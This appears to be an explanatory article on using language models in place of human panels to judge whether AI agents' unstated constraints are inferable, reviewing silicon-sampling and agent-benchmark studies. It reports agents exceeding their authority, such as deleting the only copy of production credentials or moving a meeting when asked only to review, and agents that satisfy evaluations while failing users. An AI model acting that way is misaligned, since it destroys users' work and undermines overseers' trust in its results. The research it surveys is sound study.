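# Using language models in place of human raters to judge whether an agent's unstated constraints can be inferred

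## What it means for an agent's unstated constraint to be inferable

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a file system, a mailbox or a command line, that carries out a user's instruction by choosing and running actions on its own. Researchers test agents by giving them tasks in a simulated environment and scoring what they do. Some of these tests enforce an unstated constraint, which is a limit that the instruction does not mention. The agent completes a short request but fails the test because it changed or deleted something the user would have wanted to keep. Marking an agent down for this is fair only if people would have understood the limit from the same request, which researchers normally check by asking people. A language model can answer in their place, faster and for less money. Whether its answer is good enough depends first on what people would have to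 recognise, which people would have to recognise it, and how they are asked.

### The document example

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) discusses the instruction "Delete old documents to free up space". Sirdeshmukh and Wetter read the request as excluding active projects and files without backups, though it mentions neither. An agent that simply deletes the largest old files frees the most space but may destroy work that nobody can recreate.

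Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, call an instruction "underspecified" when it leaves out which operation is meant, which object it applies to or how far it may go, so that an agent cannot be confident of acting correctly. In the document example, the operation is clear enough but the objects are not, because "old" might refer to the date of creation or of the last edit, and a ten-year-old contract may still be in force. The grading guidelines in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) treat it as common for a user to give only the goal, and they make the agent responsible for working out the safety limits.

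A test builder who writes the limit into the instruction doesn't have to show that it can be inferred, but this changes what the test measures. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran the coding agent Claude Code on pairs of tasks that differed only in whether they included a block of text stating what the user consented to. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the block and 17.1% without it. They conclude that an agent given the block checks its actions against the text and no longer has to infer any boundary. A builder who wants to measure inference therefore has to leave the limit out and show that it can still be inferred.

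### Measuring inferability

A constraint such as "spare files that have no backup" is inferable for a named population if enough people sampled from that population recognise it when shown only what the agent can see. If *k* of the *n* people sampled recognise the constraint, its panel share is *k*/*n*, which must reach a threshold that the builder fixed in advance.

The two limits in the document example need separate counts. Suppose 85 of 100 home users realise that active projects should stay, but only 40 think about backups. With a threshold of 70%, the builder can enforce the first limit but not the second, at least until the scenario gives the agent more evidence of it.

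What the agent can see is hard to define precisely. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, the agent starts with the request and a description of the apps involved and learns the rest by exploring. A constraint qualifies only if the agent can discover it this way. A panel should therefore see the request together with what the agent's tools would show, such as folder names, dates of last edits and backup status. But if the builder gives the panel a table with a "last backup" column that reads "never" in half the rows, the column gives them a hint that the agent lacks, because the agent has to think of checking the backups itself.

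Whether a constraint counts as inferable also depends on the population chosen to infer it. A systems administrator who reads "delete" thinks of backups, while someone clearing out a family laptop may not know whether the files have any. An obvious choice is the people who would give the instruction, such as phone users for a phone assistant, or engineers for an agent that removes stale branches from a code repository. One can also argue for using specialists in every case, because people hire help for the things they would overlook themselves. That standard is defensible but stricter, and a builder who adopts it should say so. Surveys offered as evidence in court raise the same issue. The survey guide in the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for US judges, has separate headings for whether the sample reflects the population and whether only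 qualified respondents took part.

In practice, researchers tend to ask people who are easy to recruit and familiar with computing. For *DelegationBench*, a test of when agents should check with the user before acting, Pochampally (2026) relied on three computer science students with AI experience. They agreed only moderately on whether the agent should act at all (a Krippendorff's alpha of .543, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give), and Pochampally treats their labels as an informed reference point, not as ground truth. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about handing everyday tasks to agents, drew mostly on people who knew AI systems well and used them often, and it lists as a limitation that less experienced people may reason about delegation differently. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that their scenarios reflect their own perspective and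 may not match what users of other ages, cultures and technical backgrounds expect.

The threshold for calling a constraint inferable could be a majority of raters or all of them. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the share of a panel that infers a constraint. Its scenarios are everyday choices that depend on an unstated requirement. Five raters from a pool of 22 judged each version of each scenario, and a scenario was kept only if at least four of the five preferred the same action. With further checks on confidence and wording, 100 of 141 candidates passed. The raters picked an action and did not have to name the requirement, so the figure shows that people acted as if they had noticed it, which falls slightly short of showing that they had.

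The puzzle that prompted this line of work shows how much the exact threshold matters. Someone wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a post on the blog of the software company Opper, reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive", and had expected far more. The requirement looks self-evident once stated, but it passes a majority rule and fails a four-fifths rule. With panels of five, the result under the four-fifths rule would be nearly random, because if each rater has a 71.5% chance of saying "drive", at least four out of five will do so about 56% of the time.

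If the threshold for calling a constraint inferable is lowered when a mistake would be catastrophic, such as losing files that have no backup, a failing score no longer shows that the agent missed something most people would have caught. Lowering the threshold in these cases may still be sound safety policy.

### Own-reading, verdict and prediction questions

A builder can ask a human or model rater whether a constraint is inferable in at least three ways, illustrated below with the backup constraint.

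- Own-reading question: "A user tells an assistant with access to this folder: 'Delete old documents to free up space.' What limits, if any, do you see on what the assistant may delete?"
- Verdict question: "The assistant had to spare files without a backup. Could it reasonably have inferred this from the instruction and the folder?"
- Prediction question: "Out of 100 people who use a computer at home, how many would recognise from the instruction and the folder that files without a backup should stay?"

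The own-reading question is closest to the definition of panel share, because each person either produces the constraint or does not. But the answers are free text, so somebody has to decide whether "I'd be careful with anything important" counts as mentioning backups. The verdict question gives a clear yes or no, but the yes is an opinion about what would have been reasonable. The prediction question asks people to estimate the panel share itself. In principle, one good forecaster could replace the panel, so this question appeals to anyone thinking of using a model.

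A person's honest answers to the three questions can seem inconsistent. Our laptop owner might list no limits at all, then agree that sparing files without backups was reasonable to expect, then guess that 30 people in 100 would have thought of it. An administrator might think of that limit immediately but predict that hardly anyone else would. Some people who would spare those files would attribute that to their own caution and deny that the instruction implies it.

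The verdict question gives the answer away. People tend to overrate how foreseeable an outcome was once they know it, which psychologists call hindsight bias, and a rater who has just read the constraint has trouble imagining not having thought of it. Survey researchers see a related effect when they name an answer. After the 2008 presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked Americans which one issue had mattered most. When the economy was on a list of five issues, 58% chose it, but when people had to answer in their own words, 35% mentioned it. The gap should run in the same direction for a question about file deletion, though there is no reason to expect it to be 23 points. The open question carries the opposite risk, because people leave out what seems too obvious to mention. A low own-reading share for "do not delete the operating system" would therefore be weak evidence that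 people can't infer the constraint. The true share probably lies somewhere between the results of the two questions.

Naming the constraint can mislead models as well. Li and colleagues made a second version of each scenario in which a small edit removed the hidden requirement (replacing a couch with a lamp, for instance), so that the easy option became the right one. They had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. The model graded all 480 answers correctly when the rubric contained only the question, the correct answer and the response. When the rubric also stated the original requirement, the model marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to the edited scenarios as wrong. Grading an answer differs from judging what people would infer, and the second rubric was misleading for the edited scenarios, but a verdict question also names the constraint for the rater.

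Smaller changes to a question can also affect a model's answer. Pochampally put the same 48 decisions to ten models in five equivalent formats. Across formats, the share of cases in which a model chose to act varied by between 4.2 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 (GPT-OSS-20B). A statement that "the model judged the constraint inferable" is therefore incomplete without the question the model was asked.

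### Errors in certification

Certifying a constraint means accepting it as inferable and letting the test enforce it. If the test's builder certifies a constraint that people would not infer, the agent loses marks for failing to guess it, and its developers may train it to hedge and ask about everything.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports what may be a large instance. Among the recorded actions of three coding agents on maintenance tasks, 143 were out of bounds according to the benchmark's reference answers, and 132 of these broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. In 384 new runs with the rules added to the requests, the agents proposed no out-of-bounds actions. The original violations are therefore little evidence of whether these agents respect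 limits they know of. They also do not quite show that the limits were unfair, because a rule can be obvious without being stated. One rule protected files belonging to other users, which many engineers would have guessed. Others confined the work to a particular software component, which seems much harder to guess. Only a panel could determine which of the rules were inferable.

People can also accept actions that a builder is sure are off limits. In some of Pochampally's scenarios, the agent's action goes beyond the user's instruction, such as moving a meeting when the user only asked for a review of tomorrow's calendar. Across twelve such scenarios, the three students voted to let the agent act 52.8% of the time, while all ten models treated the boundary as nearly absolute.

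The opposite mistake is to reject a constraint that people would infer. Qu and colleagues describe a request to tidy a folder of five files, one of which, named .env.old, holds the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents they show deleted it. If hurried raters skim the listing and take the file for junk, the share who infer the constraint will be too low, the builder will drop the scenario, and a failure that would have horrified the user will never show up in any score. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, warns more generally of agents that satisfy the evaluation but fail the person who gave them the task.

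For a given way of asking, a higher threshold lets fewer unfair items into the test but rejects more fair ones. Wrong rejections are harder to catch afterwards, because developers can find and complain about an unfair item in the test but don't see the items that were left out.

### Why builders turn to models

Li and colleagues paid their raters $35 an hour. Five people judging four versions of 141 candidate scenarios makes 2,820 judgments, which at a minute each would cost a modest $1,650 or so in wages. The greater burden was the other work needed to get 100 usable scenarios, which included recruiting and training 22 people, getting ethics approval, and running three rounds so that nobody saw two versions of the same scenario.

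Many agent tests are larger. Qu and colleagues have 500 scenarios, and Ji and colleagues derive 2,208 prompts from 69 task families. Ji and colleagues base their boundaries on documented incidents, known software vulnerabilities and the behaviour of the tools. This shows that a boundary matters, but not that people would recognise it from the prompt. They also acknowledge that the minimal scope may be debatable for a few tasks. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, expanded 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks, and had two annotators review 35 of them.

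Speed may matter even more than price, because builders now write and revise scenarios with models, and each revision can change what a reader would infer. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used this approach to assemble 1,145 questions, each containing a trap in the form of an unmet prerequisite. Experts wrote the first examples, a model generated more from them, and three model-based checkers screened every candidate and every rewritten version, a pace no human panel could match. The checkers tested whether the trap was still present, whether a solver could get around it and whether the wording sounded natural. They did not check how many people would have noticed the trap.

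## The case for letting language models answer in place of people

If a model could estimate how many people would recognise a constraint, builders could check every scenario and every rewritten version of it. The argument that models can do this rests on the text they are trained on. People constantly write about what they expect of one another, as when they complain about a colleague who tidied a shared drive and lost the originals, or explain to newcomers what everyone else takes for granted. A language model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of such text, and to do that well it has to learn how people usually react to a given act. On this view, the model has already learned most of what a human panel would say, and querying it costs almost nothing.

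*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language may store culture more systematically than many theories of cultural evolution assume. Language may even be a better guide to what people think than one person's experience. When a person is asked what "people" would think of a deleted folder, they draw on their own habits and those of the people they know. A model's training text comes from a vast number of authors, whose quirks partly cancel out. A builder also needs only the share of a panel that would answer yes, which is an average, and a model that estimates this average well doesn't have to think like any particular panel member.

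### Silicon samples

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, credit Argyle and colleagues (2023) with introducing the silicon sample. Argyle and colleagues took thousands of real participants in large American surveys and wrote a short description of each from recorded details such as age, race and party. They began each prompt with one of these descriptions, so that OpenAI's GPT-3 would continue the text as that person might, and recorded its answer to a survey question. The answers for all the participants form a silicon sample with the same mix of backgrounds as the survey. Argyle and colleagues called the match between the model's patterns of answers and those of real groups "algorithmic fidelity". In American politics, they found it high enough for researchers to explore hypotheses on a silicon sample before paying for a human one.

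A builder could do the same for the backup constraint by describing a hundred home users to the model, one at a time, asking it to answer the own-reading question as each user, and counting how many answers mention backups.

Models can also be given richer descriptions of the people they simulate. *Position* (2025), a paper in defence of simulating people with language models, cites a project that interviewed 1,052 people from a representative US sample and gave each transcript to a model. The simulated participants predicted the real ones' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. Because people are inconsistent, the simulations match their actual answers less than 85% of the time. If participants repeat an answer 80% of the time, for example, the match rate is 68%. Interviews also bring back the cost of recruiting people, though a builder could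 in principle interview a group of home users once and put each new scenario to their simulations. *Position* adds that most studies have used only a small fraction of the methods that can raise accuracy, so existing results may understate what simulation can do.

Language models cost far less than human raters. Lam and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 respondents to a survey in Singapore, 30 times each, on 27 questions about immigration and ethics. The roughly 1.6 million answers cost $603.60 when they asked a little at a time and $301.80 when they asked for all of a respondent's answers at once. At the higher price, the 2,820 judgments needed for Li and colleagues' candidate scenarios would cost about a dollar, compared with the estimated $1,650 or so in wages. A prompt that includes a folder listing is longer than a survey question, but the model would still be far cheaper than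 people if each judgment cost a hundred times as much.

Lam and colleagues found that simulated respondents gave "moderately faithful" averages but were too much alike. This matters even to a builder who needs only the average, because the variance of yes-or-no answers depends on the share of people who say yes. If a share *p* of people recognise a constraint, the variance of their answers is *p*(1 − *p*), so a sample that shows too little disagreement must also have the wrong share. For example, a constraint that 70% of people recognise might appear to be recognised by 90%. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal, which is one of several objections to silicon samples.

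The prediction question avoids this problem because the model estimates the share directly, without simulating individuals. *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025) describes a comparison by Nicole Meister and her colleagues of ways to get a distribution of answers from a model. The probabilities that a model assigns internally to each answer option did not resemble the distribution of human answers very closely. Asking the model to describe the likely distribution in words, or to produce 30 people's answers at once, gave more human-like variation.

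### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) is the largest test of simulated respondents. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, for example about vaccines, and the others don't. Everyone then answers the same question, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans, had it answer as those people under each condition, and calculated the effect the same way.

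The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Miller reports a correlation of 0.85 for an earlier version of the analysis with 476 effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions at once, the correlations were lower but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

The correlations stayed high even for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, which suggests that the model was not just recalling published results. This matters to test builders because their scenarios are new by design. *AI可测试性格，并预测人类反应* (Feng, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a smaller result of the same kind. Researchers in Israel had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on a psychiatric manual and the other on an astrology textbook.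 Before any of the 600 participants had taken them, the model predicted with high accuracy the average answers and how answers to different questions would correlate. Miller notes that newer models are harder to test in this way because their training data include more recent studies and some can search the web.

GPT-4 was much worse at judging how large the effects were. The economist Steve Bickley, in a commentary on the *Nature* paper, puts its estimates at around twice the real size. Suppose a builder wants to know whether showing the date of the last backup beside each file would make the backup constraint inferable. The human share without the dates is 40%, and the model predicts that adding them would raise it to 80%. If the model's estimate of the increase is double the real size here too, the true share with the dates is 60%, below a threshold of 70%. The model would still be useful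 for choosing which of several clues helps most. The builder could also halve every predicted increase, but only human data could show whether halving is right for questions about agents.

The researchers don't recommend dropping human participants. Luke Hewitt, one of Ashokkumar's co-authors, told Miller that replacing human experiments with simulations could do harm. Hewitt would trust a model only for uses close enough to those on which somebody has validated it, and thinks most uses don't yet qualify. Hewitt would still simulate a study first and use the results to choose conditions or wording, where a wrong prediction does less damage. Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. For an agent test, Hewitt's advice would mean using a model to sort and revise candidate scenarios while people still decide which constraints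 the test may enforce.

### Predicting everyday norms

Strimling and colleagues asked models directly for the average rating instead of simulating individual people. Their subject, the mostly unwritten rules about what is appropriate where, is also closer to unstated constraints. They paired each of 37 everyday behaviours, such as belching, reading and flirting, with each of 15 situations, such as in church, on a bus and at a job interview, which gave 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of these on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), giving each scenario about 40 ratings.

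The prompt for the models described the same scale and asked them to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated the scenario. It then told them to "estimate the average rating that these U.S. respondents would give", without comment, and said they could use two decimals. This is a prediction question that asks for an average rating instead of a share. The prompt also explained that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. Strimling and colleagues gave each model each scenario five times and averaged the answers.

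Estimates from GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired, explained 89% of the variance in the human averages (an *R*² of 0.89). For three models that the researchers tested in August 2025, *R*² ranged from 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.91 for GPT-5. GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the human average by a mean of 0.68 points, and no participant's ratings were closer. Participants could give only whole numbers, but even when the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's estimates to match, they were closer than the ratings of 553 of the 555 participants. The other three models' rounded estimates were closer than the ratings of between 96.0% and 98.7% of participants.

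GPT-5 had a higher *R*² than GPT-4.5 but also a larger average error (0.81 points). A model that ranks scenarios correctly but rates them all too high can still have a high *R*². A test with a fixed threshold depends on the level of the ratings, so average error matters more.

GPT-4.5's worst errors were much larger than its average error. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.02, where people gave 7.72, and reading in church at 2.73, where people gave 6.43. Its ratings were too high for running at a football game (7.77 against 4.55) and reading on a downtown sidewalk (7.64 against 4.45). Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models took "reading in church" to mean someone absorbed in a book during the service, while people thought of hymns and prayers. If they are right, the error should worry test builders, because recognising an unstated constraint also depends on understanding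 what a short phrase means in its setting. The human ratings also come only from Americans. Other studies test models on norms in other cultures, and Arbel's experiments test them on legal questions.

### How many people a model is worth

The models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own, which makes the models' beating nearly every participant less impressive than it sounds. Someone who thinks it is fine to eat on a bus counts as inaccurate whenever most others disagree, even if they know this. Strimling and colleagues reply that when people rate appropriateness, they are largely reporting what they think the shared norm is, so people and models were estimating the same standard. They also acknowledge the mismatch as a limitation and suggest giving people the prediction task too. Ashokkumar and colleagues' comparison is fairer in this respect because the human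 forecasters were also predicting. GPT-4 roughly tied with their pooled forecasts.

The reply works less well for unstated constraints, because the panel is there to record whether people think of them. If a home user never thinks of backups, the panel should record that rather than treat it as a misjudgment of a norm.

A comparison with the average of a small panel is more useful. Strimling and colleagues don't make one, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation.

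1. The median standard error of the human averages was 0.32 with about 40 raters. Individual ratings of a typical scenario therefore had a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40 ≈ 2.02 points.
2. The average of *n* randomly chosen people has a standard error of 2.02/√*n*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average miss is about 0.8 times that, or 1.62/√*n*.
3. Setting 1.62/√*n* equal to GPT-4.5's average error of 0.68 gives *n* ≈ 5.7.

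By this estimate, GPT-4.5 is about as accurate as the average of six people's answers. One person alone would be off by about 1.6 points, so a model can be more accurate than every individual and still only match the average of a few people.

| Model | Average error (0–9 scale) | Participants beaten, rounded estimates | Equivalent panel (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 99.6% | 5.7 people |
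| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 98.7% | 4.5 people |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 97.8% | 4.0 people |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 96.0% | 3.5 people |

The calculation treats the median scenario as typical, although the standard errors ran from 0.04 to 0.53. It also treats the average of 40 ratings as exact, and allowing for the error in that average raises GPT-4.5's figure to about 6.5. The count of 40 may be too low, since 555 people rating 50 scenarios each would supply 50 ratings per scenario. With 50 ratings the figure is about seven, so the model is still equivalent to only a small panel of people.

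Six people may still be enough to match current practice, since Li and colleagues used five raters for each version of a scenario and Pochampally used three students. No published study appears to have tested whether the same accuracy carries over to panel shares. If it did, a model's estimate of a share near 70% would be off by about 15 percentage points on average. Such an estimate would usually distinguish the two limits in the document example, which have shares of 85% and 40%, but it could not reliably tell 65% from 75%.

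A model also makes a different kind of error than a small panel does. A panel of six errs because of who happens to be in it, so its errors vary from panel to panel and shrink as the builder adds people. On the assumptions above, a panel of six would miss by 2.44 points or more in about two of the 555 scenarios. GPT-4.5 missed by that much in ten, and its 4.70-point miss on waving to a friend would be almost impossible for six randomly chosen raters. Asking GPT-4.5 again would not help much, because its estimates were already averages of five answers.

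Adding other models helps, but less than adding people. Strimling and colleagues compared the models' signed errors, meaning how far each estimate was above or below the human average. The errors were positively correlated for every pair of models, from 0.29 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.60 for GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a mean of 0.49 across the six pairs. Perhaps 0.1 of this correlation comes from comparing all the models with the same imperfect human averages. With a mean correlation of 0.49, and if the four models' errors were equally large, averaging their estimates would reduce the error only as much as averaging 1.6 models with independent errors. On some scenarios, averaging would barely help. For example, all four models rated mumbling at the movies between two and three points too low, perhaps because they missed that mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

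## The case against replacing human respondents

Researchers can measure a model's accuracy only on questions that people have also answered. But a test builder who skips the human panel would be using the model on constraints that nobody has rated. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) argue that even if a model closely matches human answers on some questions, that does not justify relying on it for questions people haven't answered.

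### Old questions and new ones

Many studies that favour silicon samples follow a pattern that Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate". The researchers show that a model reproduces some known human results, then use it in place of people on related questions. Hullman and colleagues draw on Ludwig and colleagues (2025) to set out two conditions that would make this safe.

Checking a model against human raters assumes that the model has not seen the questions in training. Suppose a builder finds that a model agrees with Li and colleagues' raters on 95% of their published scenarios. If the model's training text included those scenarios, part of that agreement is memory, and the model may do much worse on scenarios the builder wrote last week. The companies behind the models that imitate people best typically don't publish their training data, so the builder can't check. Hullman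 and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects. Only one, an earlier version of Ashokkumar and colleagues' work, tested the models on new scenarios.

The other condition is that the model's errors are unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare. Suppose a model overstates the panel share by 10 points for constraints about privacy and understates it by 10 for constraints about files. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the two groups is off by 20 points. The builder would enforce privacy limits that people don't infer and drop file limits that they do, and agents would look careless about privacy partly because of the model's errors. If *Z* is 1 for privacy constraints and 0 for the others, and ε is the model's error, the estimated difference is off by Cov(*Z*, ε)/Var(*Z*). This error can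 be large even when the model is highly accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, cited by Hullman and colleagues, labels with 90% accuracy produced an estimate with roughly 30% bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Models' errors seem to depend on the topic. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) had GPT-4 stand in for the participants in 154 experiments from psychology and management journals, in which people read a scenario and answered questions about it. According to Hullman and colleagues, an updated version of the study found that models reproduced 42% of main effects when the topic was socially sensitive, such as race or gender, compared with 77% when it was not.

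GPT-4 reproduced the direction and statistical significance of 76.0% of the main effects that were significant in people. But it also produced significant results for 71.6% of the effects that were not significant in people, and Hullman and colleagues report a figure of up to 83% from the updated version of the study, depending on the model. Because these rates are so close, a significant result from GPT-4 is weak evidence that people would show the effect. If a builder uses the model to test whether renaming a folder "Archive" makes people more likely to leave it alone, the result might be significant whether or not the name matters to people.

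Some of the extra findings may be real, since a small study can miss a real effect. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 samples 1.5 times as large as the originals, and simulated answers tend to vary less than human ones, so even tiny differences become statistically significant. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may be amplifying weak effects or producing false ones. Either way, a builder has a problem if a change that moves the real share by one point looks decisive.

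Defenders can point to Ashokkumar and colleagues' results on studies too recent for GPT-4 to have memorised. Hullman and colleagues credit Manning and Horton (2025) with a way around the training problem. The researcher lists every scenario of interest, draws some at random and collects human answers for those. The researcher then uses some of the answers to choose a prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. That measurement applies to the whole list, even if the model has memorised part of it. A benchmark with 500 scenarios is such a list. But the method needs human ratings, and its result does not extend to scenarios that the builder adds or rewrites later.

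In *Validating language models as study participants*, a blog post about the paper, Hullman applies the same conditions to models that label text. A builder who runs a human panel but uses a model to decide which free-text answers mention backups would still have to meet them. Hullman does expect models to be more useful for labelling than for answering surveys, because people's labels are usually less noisy than their survey answers.

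### Choices made by the analyst

Researchers who make a silicon sample must choose a model, a temperature (how random the model's answers are), a prompt format and the details to give about each person. Cummins (2025) tested how much such choices matter by generating the same silicon sample in 252 ways, in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. The human data came from 85 people who filled in two questionnaires, one about whether people get what they deserve and one about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins used nine models and varied their temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic information, and whether the model answered everything at once, one questionnaire at a time or one question at a time.

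People's scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the silicon samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, and small changes in the settings could shift it. GPT-3.5 nearly matched the human correlation, at 0.24, with a temperature of 1, full demographic information and one question at a time. Raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the correlation to −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 changed it to 0.00.

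Cummins scored each configuration on how well it ranked the participants, matched the spread of their answers and recovered the correlation between the questionnaires, and none did well on all three. Matching the spread on one questionnaire did not predict matching it on the other, and configurations that ranked participants better on the question of just deserts tended to recover the correlation less accurately. This may be partly because the tasks call for different inputs. Detailed demographics helped models rank people, but the configurations that most reliably recovered the correlation used little or no demographic information.

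Cummins then repeated one of Argyle and colleagues' studies in 66 ways, using 500 of the original survey's respondents. Argyle and colleagues had measured how strongly pairs of survey variables, such as ideology and vote, were associated in human and simulated data, and found that the two sets of associations correlated at 0.72. Cummins's correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, and 13 configurations produced too little usable output to score. The best configuration used GPT-3.5 at a high temperature with full information, a combination that had recovered the correlation poorly in the first study.

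Much of the spread in the first study could be noise, because 85 people are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. When Cummins used one half of the participants to predict the correlation in the other half, the median error was 0.24, barely better than the 0.26 for silicon samples. A builder also needs to know the share of people who give each answer, not a correlation. Cummins's closest measure of this is the distance between the human and simulated distributions of answers, which on a yes-or-no question equals the error in the share. That distance averaged 7% of the scale for gut feelings and 19% for just deserts, compared with 3% and 5% between two halves of the human sample. By this measure, a typical silicon sample did worse than about 40 people, and how much worse depended on the questionnaire.

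The freedom to choose settings creates another problem when a constraint has to pass a threshold, because a builder can keep trying configurations until one passes it. Suppose that 60% of people would recognise a constraint, the threshold is 70%, and estimates from different configurations scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one configuration has a 16% chance of giving an estimate above the threshold. If the errors were independent, a builder who tried ten configurations would have an 82% chance of finding at least one that did. Real configurations share some of their errors, so the true chance would be lower. A builder could do this without being dishonest, by adjusting the prompt until the results look sensible.

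Cummins recommends fixing the criterion for success in advance and reporting how the result varies across plausible settings. Choosing the best settings on half of the human data and testing them on the other half worked fairly well in the second study, where the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.80, but not in the first, where the error grew from 0.003 to 0.38. Choosing a steady model may help more, since changes of format hardly affected the steadiest one in Pochampally's test.

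### Averages without disagreement

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four models with a lookup table. The table takes a person's age, education and similar details and returns the most common answer among real people like them. On ten questions from the US General Social Survey, the table predicted 58.9% of individual answers correctly, and the best model only tied with it. On 16 questions about values from a survey of 63 countries, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time when they had to give a single answer. Larger models did not solve the problem. But a builder doesn't need to know which particular home users would think of backups, so this failure alone is a weak argument against replacing human raters.

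In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) treated each person's answers to 100 survey questions as a point and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. Their score is the 95th percentile of these distances divided by the same figure for distances between real people, so a second human sample scores about 1. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the American National Election Studies. A baseline that drew each answer separately from the human distribution, ignoring which answers go together, scored better, at 1.16 and 1.25.

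The baseline had an advantage, since Kumagae and Kaneko fitted it to the same people they scored it on. But even when they adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution on every question, the scores stayed above 1.12. Matching each question separately did not produce realistic combinations of answers. This matters when a scenario enforces several constraints at once. If 80% of people recognise each of three constraints, the share who recognise all three is 80% if the same people recognise each one, and 51% if recognising one is independent of recognising the others. A model could therefore estimate each share perfectly and still be wrong about how many people would pass the scenario.

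Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found that models matched the average answers of similar people better than they matched individuals. They built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the details of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared the simulated and real answers to 15 attitude questions. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average for people with the same profile, and those from GPT-5-mini at 0.55, while real participants' answers correlated with that average at 0.44. The two models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the person they were imitating. The models give the answer that is typical of a profile and leave out most of the differences between people who share it. Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't recover those differences, because the variation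 between its answers was only 12% of the human variation that the profile leaves unexplained.

If a model gives every simulated person the typical answer, the average on a rating scale can still be right. When half of a group answers 4 and half answers 6, a simulated group in which everyone answers 5 has the same average. A yes-or-no question has no middle answer, so the same error can distort the result. Suppose home users fall into three equally large profiles, in which 55%, 60% and 65% of people recognise the backup constraint. The share across a human panel would be 60%, but a model that gives everyone the typical answer for their profile would report 100%, and the constraint would pass a 70% threshold that it should fail. If the true shares were all below 50%, the model would report 0%. A simple majority rule would give the right result in both cases, but any stricter threshold would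 wrongly pass some constraints that only a modest majority recognises.

In Lam and colleagues' study, silicon samples kept on average only 24% of the standard deviation in people's answers when the model answered a little at a time. If answers to a yes-or-no question lost the same proportion of their spread, constraints with true shares of 60%, 70% and 85% would all appear to have shares of about 99%. A builder who counted simulated answers might then be unable to tell a constraint that fails from one that passes comfortably. The study's survey questions were about immigration and ethics, so this calculation only illustrates how strong the effect could be.

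Models also exaggerate differences between groups. In Chen and colleagues' data, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. When the task was to find the group with the most extreme view, the models picked the wrong one at least half the time. Nobody has run the same comparison on computer skills. If the pattern holds, a model told to answer as a home user would understate home users' awareness of backups, and one told to answer as an administrator would overstate administrators' awareness. The error would be largest when a careful builder specifies a population.

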